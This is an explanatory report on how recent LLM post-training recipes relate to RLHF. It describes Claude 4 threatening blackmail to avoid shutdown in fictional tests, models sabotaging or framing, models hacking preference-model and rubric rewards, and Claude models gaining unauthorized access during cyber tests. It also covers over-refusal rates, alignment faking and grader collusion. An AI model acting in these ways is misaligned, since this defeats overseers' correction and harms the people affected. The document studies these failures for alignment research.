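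Replacing the raters did not prevent overoptimization either. Like RLHF models, Constitutional AI models that were trained too long learned to exploit their preference model. They answered harmful prompts too harshly or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Written principles can also conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one principle against another, and found thousands of cases where the written guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading. Human raters also disagree, but a developer can find and rewrite a contradictory sentence.

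### The gap in Claude 4's training

Anthropic's safety training worked less well once Claude became an agent that used tools. In 2025, the company tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent learns from a company's email that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair to avoid being shut down.

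In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded that the behavior came mainly from a lack of relevant safety training, rather than from alignment training that accidentally rewarded it or from training in other skills. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for making the model helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough while people used Claude mostly for conversation.

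Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. Two experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character Anthropic had trained. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, with nothing else changed, reduced the misbehavior.

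They also report that further reinforcement learning improved the models' behavior, which they take as evidence that Anthropic's existing training was not to blame. This evidence is weaker because they ran the reinforcement learning on smaller models and only on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Claude 4's training in coding or other skills may still have contributed.

This is the closest thing to a documented downside of staying with an old RLHF recipe. Anthropic had begun selling an agent but was still collecting most of its alignment data for a chatbot. This fits Arthur's point that people may keep a technology after conditions change. But the problem came from the situations the data covered, and a lab that used DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations would probably have had it too.

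Anthropic also revised its methods quickly. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training, and it had changed its methods by Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months after Claude Opus 4. This would have been harder for a company locked into its existing methods.

### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

To reduce this misbehavior, the researchers first had Claude generate thousands of situations like those in the test, each with a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%.

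They also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse, probably because that model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in these situations. The problem therefore lay in the preference model as well as in the data Anthropic fed to its pipeline. This learned reward model had been trained for earlier uses of Claude and could not reliably pick out the examples needed for a new use.

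Next, the researchers added instructions while generating the transcripts, for example telling the assistant to think carefully about its role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but now it also explained its values. Training on these answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

In the most efficient data, which looked quite different from the test, the person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the operators should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. About 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

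| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

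The last row shows results for a version of the advice data that left out one step. Normally, after drafting each answer, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, almost all the benefit disappeared. The step closely resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues had used more than three years earlier, with weaker models and a much shorter constitution, mainly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

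Training on scenarios close to the test can also improve the score without improving the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The model trained on the advice data also scored best among the experimental models on a broader automated assessment, which is good evidence that the data's effect was not limited to the three tests.

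### Training on documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning departs further from RLHF. Claude writes texts that resemble ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and fiction, and a base model learns to predict them. Some discuss Claude's constitution, and others are stories about AIs that follow it. The researchers wanted variety, so they also allowed neutral and critical documents.

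The training uses none of RLHF's five components. Nobody compares answers, no model scores them, and there is no reinforcement learning in this step.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the format matters by converting the same material into questions and answers. Models trained on documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents and how to use them mostly from conversations. A model trained to recite unfamiliar facts in a chat might learn that the assistant makes things up.

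The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 of them depict AIs with healthy psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation. Many concern ordinary conversations, and none target blackmail. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best result, a large set of documents that emphasized stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate counts only blackmail, and it is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because this experiment began with a base model that had only brief chat training.

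Across the experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also behaved better, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not completely identify with the character it has learned about.

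Anthropic still uses reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Three had first been trained on constitutional documents, and the benefit of that training lasted throughout the reinforcement learning. The researchers say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and that they would not expect documents to prevent reward hacking in an environment that rewards it.

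Another of their fixes barely changed the training method. They took existing reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful chat requests, varied the instructions, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the tasks. The model's scores on the agent tests still improved faster than with the original tasks alone. Small changes to tasks Anthropic already had could therefore close part of the gap in Claude 4's training.

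### How OpenAI trains on written rules

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a different way to train on written principles. A reasoning model learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules and recalls the relevant ones before it answers. To create the training data, a model receives the rules with each prompt and reasons about how they apply. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes a model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model has to recall the rules from memory. In the reinforcement learning that follows, an AI judge that can read the rules scores the answers.

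This method needs no human comparisons, but it keeps more of RLHF than document training does because a judge still scores what the model writes. It also teaches the model to apply rules to a request, whereas Anthropic's documents are meant to change what the model expects an AI to be like. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models to the base model. If that is right, a model can learn the rules and still revert to earlier behavior, as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 did.

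OpenAI sets out its broader rules in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. The company has since tried other ways to produce good behavior that carries over to new situations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, reinforcement learning on beneficial traits.

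### Whether training on documents survives later training

Model Spec Midtraining, a 2026 method by Chloe Li and others, trains the base model on documents about its specification during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then uses examples of good behavior. Such examples can usually be explained in several ways, and the documents are meant to lead the model to the right explanation. Three of the method's five authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

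If a shipping clerk always picks the cheapest crew, and the company's fairness rules would always select the same crew, nobody can tell from these choices whether the clerk cares about fairness or money. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this ambiguity in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow a charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples.

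When the crew that fit the charter was later different from the most profitable one, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The two copies learned different motives from the same examples, which confirms the main idea of Model Spec Midtraining.

But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. In the reverse test, the share of choices that favored profit fell less, from 92% to 46%.

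Documents also had limited success with rules that the examples never demonstrated. The fine-tuning examples showed only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Compliance improved less when the documents described those two clauses without examples of clerks applying them. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of the method, teaching behavior that nobody can demonstrate.

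Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a third model, documents about the charter raised the rate at which the model followed it by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

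OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model like o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly, then gave both the same reasoning training. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents. On tests of agents, neither differed from a copy trained without such documents. On conversations, both did at least as well as that copy, so training on the subject of alignment may have helped more than whether the documents showed good or bad behavior.

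These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning, but the studies used different later training. Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, which its documents also encouraged. OpenAI trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks and deliberately left out safety, while Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fit either motive. The most likely explanation is that the documents' effect lasts only when later training supports it. The documents also differed, as OpenAI's were about AIs in general, whereas many of Anthropic's described Claude and its constitution.

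The outside tests are also limited, because Baines and colleagues used an invented world, ran most experiments only once, and expect that leading labs have better methods. But a real training run is likely to contain some examples that conflict with a lab's principles, such as coding tasks that reward a shortcut. If so, training on principles makes the quality of the remaining rewards more important.

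Anthropic's later experience is also a reason for caution. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The evidence from real use is similar. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, but the documents and advice were supposed to correct faults similar to these.

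*Teaching Claude Why* is still good evidence that explaining principles works better than demonstrating behavior alone. But it measured the gain on a few fictional tests and one broader assessment, and more capable agents keep encountering situations those tests did not cover.

### Why labs did not train on principles sooner

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed moving alignment into pretraining, arguing that it is better for a model to learn good behavior from the start than to learn bad behavior and then unlearn it. If they were right, the three years that passed before Anthropic described its document training in 2026 might be a sign that RLHF had crowded out a better method.

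The researchers' best technique was conditional training. A program scored every sentence or line of code in the training data, and the researchers put a marker before each one to label it good or bad. The model then learned to predict the text as usual. When they used the model, they started with the good marker. The model could thus learn facts from offensive text without producing similar text, whereas filtering out the offensive text would have removed those facts from the training data.

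Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using feedback throughout pretraining also worked better than adding the same feedback later. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, a model given feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one given it only in the second half of training and 0.0023 for one given it only in about the last tenth.

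These results were strong on the measures used, but they gave labs little reason to abandon RLHF. The models had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and could not hold a useful conversation. The feedback came from a toxicity classifier, a personal information detector and a Python style checker, so none of it covered helpfulness or honesty. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method closest to RLHF, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Since PPO can fail badly with the wrong settings, their experiment doesn't show how conditional training would have compared with a well-tuned RLHF pipeline.

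Large labs, including Google and Anthropic, knew about the idea. Google put similar markers into a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data in 2023, with good results for toxicity. Two of the paper's authors, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, were affiliated with Anthropic, and Bowman later worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

Experimenting with pretraining is also risky. If a lab chooses the wrong principles for RLHF, it can retrain a finished model in a fraction of the time, but a mistake in pretraining may mean repeating the most expensive part of the process. OpenAI chose to study midtraining partly because a change there is easier to make safe than a change to pretraining, and so more likely to be adopted. This intermediate stage was itself fairly new as a distinct part of training, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The risk of changing pretraining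 would have discouraged labs even if RLHF had never existed, so it isn't evidence of lock-in.

The 2026 method also needed a model that could write hundreds of millions of tokens of varied, accurate text about a long constitution. Researchers in 2023 mostly lacked such a model. The importance of Claude's final rewrite suggests that weaker models would have produced much less useful data.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still described pretraining's influence on a model's character as understudied, and criticized the common assumption that pretraining produces a neutral base for later training to shape. In its experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters, extra pretraining documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect without removing it. Leading labs could have run a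 test of that size in 2023. RLHF's success probably made the question seem less urgent, until Claude 4's failures gave Anthropic a reason to investigate it.

This neglect is a mild form of lock-in, because the method labs already used influenced what they thought was worth testing. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call it an avoidable error, because in 2023 nobody had shown that training on principles would produce a better assistant than RLHF. In 2026, training on principles still works best alongside reinforcement learning.

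## What post-training recipes of 2025 and 2026 still take from RLHF

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences still matter in some recipes, but often only in a short last stage, with a model in place of human raters. Enough developers of open models have described their methods that we can trace what happened to RLHF's five components.

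### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The best-known example of RLVR comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped SFT, and trained it with GRPO on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It called the result R1-Zero. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each answer. It compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs code against prepared tests, and also rewards the model for separating its reasoning from its final answer.
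3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with clipping and a KL penalty like those in RLHF with PPO.

The third step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The group's average replaces the baseline that PPO gets from its value function.

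If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. Chang and colleagues tested candidate web search questions for Amazon's Rufus-Air and discarded the 15.5% that the model got wrong in all eight attempts and the 31.4% that it got right in all eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. If one answer in 16 scores above the others, its advantage is 3.75 whether the gap is a full point or a tenth of a point. This does little harm with an exact check, but an AI grader that gives partial credit can produce small gaps by mistake. Chang and colleagues dropped the division for their search training, and the model did better at every point where they compared the two versions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two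 earlier variants of GRPO. One made the same change, and the other, DAPO, loosened the clipping and skipped problems without a single correct answer. Both variants still depended mainly on the final result.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek trained it without a learned reward model because it had seen models exploit such rewards in long training runs, and retraining the reward model would have taken more computation.

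R1-Zero kept two of RLHF's five components, the judging of finished outputs and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and updated the reference model to the current model every 400 steps instead of keeping the starting model frozen. With that β, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer by exp(1000) under the formula for RLHF's ideal result, so the penalty barely limits how strongly the model can favor right answers.

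Chang and colleagues set the penalty to zero when they trained Rufus-Air on reasoning problems but restored it to 0.001 for web search, where an AI grader scored the answers. Without it, the model's choices kept growing more random. This fits the penalty's role as a guard against unreliable rewards.

### What DeepSeek added back

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but made a poor assistant, because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, gave answers that were hard to read, and did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in several stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists them in order. DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and then SFT on about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own best answers. A final round of reinforcement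 learning covered all kinds of requests.

DeepSeek fixed the language mixing with a simple formula that rewarded the model for the share of its words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

DeepSeek returned to a learned reward model and pairwise comparisons for helpfulness. It used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. DeepSeek wrote the judge's instructions in the format of Arena-Hard, so it was using a method for measuring preferences to produce training data.

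The safety reward model was trained on single answers labeled safe or unsafe, rather than on pairs. It scored the model's reasoning as well as the final summary, whereas the helpfulness model scored only the summary.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1's training therefore includes almost the whole RLHF loop, with an AI replacing the human raters for helpfulness, but only briefly, at the end of a process that mostly rewards correct answers.

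### Rubrics for answers that no program can check

Rubric rewards are another way to train on open-ended requests. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a grader scores the answer on each criterion in the rubric and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a system of this kind without human preference labels. GPT-5 reads only the prompt and writes the criteria before training begins. A smaller model then marks each criterion "yes" (1), "part" (0.5) or "no" (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average of these marks.

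Suppose the rubric for explaining the blue sky to a seven-year-old has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | A: air bounces the blue light around | B: scattering coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old could follow it | 3 | Yes | No |
| It correctly explains why blue light reaches us from all over the sky | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| It uses a comparison from everyday life | 1 | Part | No |
| Rubric score | | 0.92 | 0.33 |

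The grader also rates each answer as a whole from 0 to 10. If it gives A an 8 and B a 5, and the two parts count equally, the rewards are 0.86 and 0.42. If the prompt had set a word limit, a program would have checked that separately. The overall rating is included because an answer can meet every criterion and still be incoherent, but Weng and colleagues gradually reduced its weight during training.

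On the second version of RewardBench, this system scored 85.1, compared with 80.0 for the same grader without it and 84.1 for a strong reward model trained on preferences. On RM-Bench, the trained reward model scored higher, 92.8 to 91.1. When Weng and colleagues used the system's rewards to train four language models, the models' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. All four also improved on IFEval and IFBench, where programs check whether the model followed instructions, so the gains do not come only from learning to score well with an AI judge.

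Like RLHF, rubric-based training judges finished outputs and uses reinforcement learning, but it usually drops pairwise comparisons and the specially trained reward model. A rubric grader can score a single answer using criteria written for that request, whereas the judge in Constitutional AI chose between two answers using one general principle. Shan and Shao note that developers can also turn rubric scores into preference pairs and train with DPO.

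Human judgment enters earlier in the process. Experts may write the criteria, and when a model writes them, people still write its instructions. The graders are general assistants that have had their own post-training, probably including some on human preferences. Those preferences could especially affect the overall rating, because no written criterion limits it. Developers cannot inspect and correct them the way they can a rubric.

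The choice of criteria can also produce reward hacking. For one stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues wrote rubrics for long conversations and rewarded an answer only if it met every requirement. When they added optional criteria, about ten per conversation, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. With only the necessary criteria, its answers became shorter. Arena's operators found the same bias toward length in human votes, but here the cause was a rubric that the developers could change.

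### From one pipeline to merged specialists

In the June 2026 Interconnects podcast, Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had worked together on Olmo 3, reviewed how published recipes had changed:

- In 2022 and 2023, most developers followed InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning.
- In 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Closed labs used many rounds of RLHF.
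- In 2025, after DeepSeek-R1, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main part of post-training.
- In 2026, several developers trained a separate specialist for each field and merged the specialists into one model.

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta trained a reward model but used it only to select good answers for SFT. It followed SFT with DPO and repeated the process six times, a recipe that fit neither the old pattern nor the new one.

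The merging method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced with MiMo Flash V2. The developer first trains specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers, with the specialist in each field as its teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token. If the student gives "wavelengths" a 50% chance in its explanation for the seven-year-old and the teacher gives it 10%, training makes the student less likely to use the word.

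Distillation measures the gap between student and teacher with the same kind of divergence as RLHF's KL penalty. No reward model or rater scores the student's finished answers, whereas RLVR and rubric-based training both kept a scoring step. But the teachers learned from such scores, and the student learns the resulting behavior by imitating the teachers.

Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for the change. Training one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together eventually makes it worse at some of them, and separate teams can work on separate specialists. Training the student also uses nearly the same software as ordinary reinforcement learning. Timbers, who had discussed adding the method at Ai2, described the work as a few changes to the part of the program that updates the model.

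When NVIDIA merged more than ten specialist teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, it found that the merge worked poorly if their training had differed too much. A team that trained one specialist in an unusual way would therefore risk spoiling the merge, which could make the shared parts of the recipe harder to change.

Distillation has not become universal. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used three specialists but combined them through SFT. Zhipu's GLM-5 had separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used SFT followed by joint reinforcement learning on text and images.

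DPO largely disappeared from the leading open recipes after R1. Developers who still used preferences put them into the reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO had mainly fixed problems left by SFT on other models' answers, and that developers need it less when they produce better data of their own. Timbers was less sure that the change was justified, and suspected that developers sometimes followed fashion more than careful experiments. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Super a traditional RLHF stage, which had also gone out of fashion, and saw large gains.

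If he is right, these choices are weak evidence about which method works best. They are stronger evidence against lock-in, because developers gave up DPO within about two years even though its tools and data remained available.

### Which components six recipes keep

Three of the rows below rely on the Interconnects review. A question mark means that the review does not settle the point.

| Recipe | Judging finished outputs | Pairwise comparisons | Human raters | Learned reward model | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
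|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, with a very weak penalty |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for helpfulness | Not for the helpfulness pairs | Yes, near the end | Yes, with a very weak penalty |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in DPO | Models supplied preferences; any human share: ? | DPO needs none; RLVR stage: ? | Yes; penalty: ? |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | Yes | ? | ? | Yes, in the RLHF stage | Yes; penalty: ? |
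| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Yes, for the specialists | ? | ? | ? | Yes, for the specialists; penalty: ? |
| Rufus-Air, 2026 | Yes | Only to train the borrowed reward model | No new ratings | Yes, in the last stage | Yes; penalty zero or tiny where stated |

All six recipes judge finished outputs and use reinforcement learning. At least half still use pairwise comparisons, but DeepSeek and Ai2 had models supply the preferences, and Amazon used a reward model trained by someone else.

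Rufus-Air, which Amazon's team described in September 2026, is the clearest example of how the meaning of RLHF has changed. Chang and colleagues use the term for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Their last stage fits that definition, but they collected no human judgments for it and instead took the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Casper and colleagues' definition also includes collecting human feedback, so by their definition Amazon did only part of RLHF and relied on others for the rest.

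The team kept this stage because earlier training had made answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and had included no specific check of final answers for harmful or incoherent content. The team chose a reward model over DPO so that it could score the model's current outputs. It put the stage last and kept it short to give the model less time to exploit the preference score, which is easier to exploit than a code test. Other abilities that the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points.

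The main weakness was creative writing. Even after this stage, Rufus-Air won 53% of comparisons on that part of Arena-Hard, while Zhipu's official model, trained from the same base, won 60%. The Amazon team had not tried a reward model tuned for style, so the result does not show that new human ratings would have closed the gap.

A model can also inherit human preferences through its SFT data, even if its recipe includes no new ratings. Rufus-Air learned from nine million public examples, many with answers from other models, including DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 likewise trained Olmo 3 largely on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models. If the makers of those models used human raters, the new models may have learned some of those raters' preferences, even though their recipes don't mention them.

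### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested the effect of keeping reinforcement learning but judging answers differently. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues described 15 traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care with irreversible risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

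In one example, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease cannot find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria require the assistant to withdraw the claim clearly, invent no new citations, distinguish evidence on Crohn's from evidence on a related disease, and offer only claims the user can check. An answer that supplied another doubtful study would fail, even if the user would have liked it.

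The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with this material and compared it with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

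The traits also carried over between fields. A model whose 5% contained only health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model improved on health tests after training without health or science conversations.

The most useful experiment for understanding RLHF kept the conversations the same and changed only the reward. Rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following did not significantly improve the model on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved it on seven. Raters in ordinary RLHF often judge something close to general helpfulness, so a lab may be able to fix some of RLHF's faults by changing the criteria while keeping the training loop.

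Part of the improvement came with more refusals. In the alignment tests, the trait model refused 23.9% of requests and the ordinary model refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. The trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. On 16 tests that used real user data, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, which is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

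Like RLHF, the method uses reinforcement learning and judges finished outputs, but it replaces general preferences with criteria for each conversation, much as rubric rewards do. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or the grader that scored the answers in training. In a shorter account, they add that they did not first train the model on documents about the desired behavior, a step Anthropic had used with Claude. The gains therefore did not depend on that step.

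### Whether the newer methods fail in different ways

A lab that combines several safety methods gains most if they fail under different conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same conditions defeat them all.

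Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. They concluded that five of these apply to RLHF:

- AI becomes far more capable than people, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes the model misbehave much more widely.
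- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behavior in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

All five weaknesses also apply to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the approach used in Constitutional AI. Replacing human raters with an AI adds a sixth, because the model in training and the model that judges it could collude.

Dung and Mai did not assess RLVR, rubric rewards or DPO, but their reasoning applies to all three. DPO learns from the same judgments as RLHF, so it should share the same five weaknesses. Rubric rewards with an AI grader resemble AI feedback, although written criteria may make grading easier. RLVR differs more because its grader is a program, which should not collude with the model and can confirm solutions that few people could judge. These advantages exist only where there is a reliable check, and passing such checks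 does not show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

OpenAI's trait training provides some evidence on the third condition. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 in a model without reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model with trait training. Training on judged outputs may therefore protect against this failure better than Dung and Mai assumed, though the comparison cannot show whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

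Two methods that share a failure condition may still fail on different cases. A human rater and an AI grader may both struggle with expert medical advice but overlook different errors, in which case a lab that used both would catch more of them. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often methods fail on the same cases.

Their explanation for the shared weaknesses is still relevant to lock-in. RLHF, AI feedback and similar methods fit the usual sequence of pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, which makes them easy to adopt but also gives them that sequence's problems. The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses in their comparison, including iterated amplification, would require much larger changes or reduce performance more. A company that chooses its next method by how well it fits the existing recipe will tend to add protections that fail under the same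 conditions as its current ones.

### What closed labs leave out

These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. Chang and colleagues complain that even these developers' post-training reports tend to omit the details another team would need, with a few exceptions such as Tülu 3. Lambert finds Chinese labs much more willing than others to share technical details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish experiments and safety evaluations but not full recipes for their leading models.

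OpenAI's paper on trait training reports dozens of test results and the exact share of new data, but describes the other 95% of the data only as a standard mixture, which could contain many human comparisons or none. Dung and Mai similarly could not find out whether OpenAI trained its models with AI feedback.

Open models are also a poor sample of the industry. Many of their developers have less money for human raters and can copy behavior from stronger models. If these developers collect fewer new human ratings, the reason could be their budgets, and the largest labs may still be buying comparisons. But the largest labs also have the best automated graders, so they could instead have replaced more of their raters than open-model developers have.

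Evidence that RLHF is the default in 2026, or that labs have abandoned it, is therefore available only for models with published recipes. For Claude, GPT and Gemini, outsiders do not know how much of the final training uses human comparisons or how strongly those comparisons affect the result. The companies that make these models also invested earliest and most heavily in RLHF, so lock-in would be most likely at the companies for which there is the least evidence.
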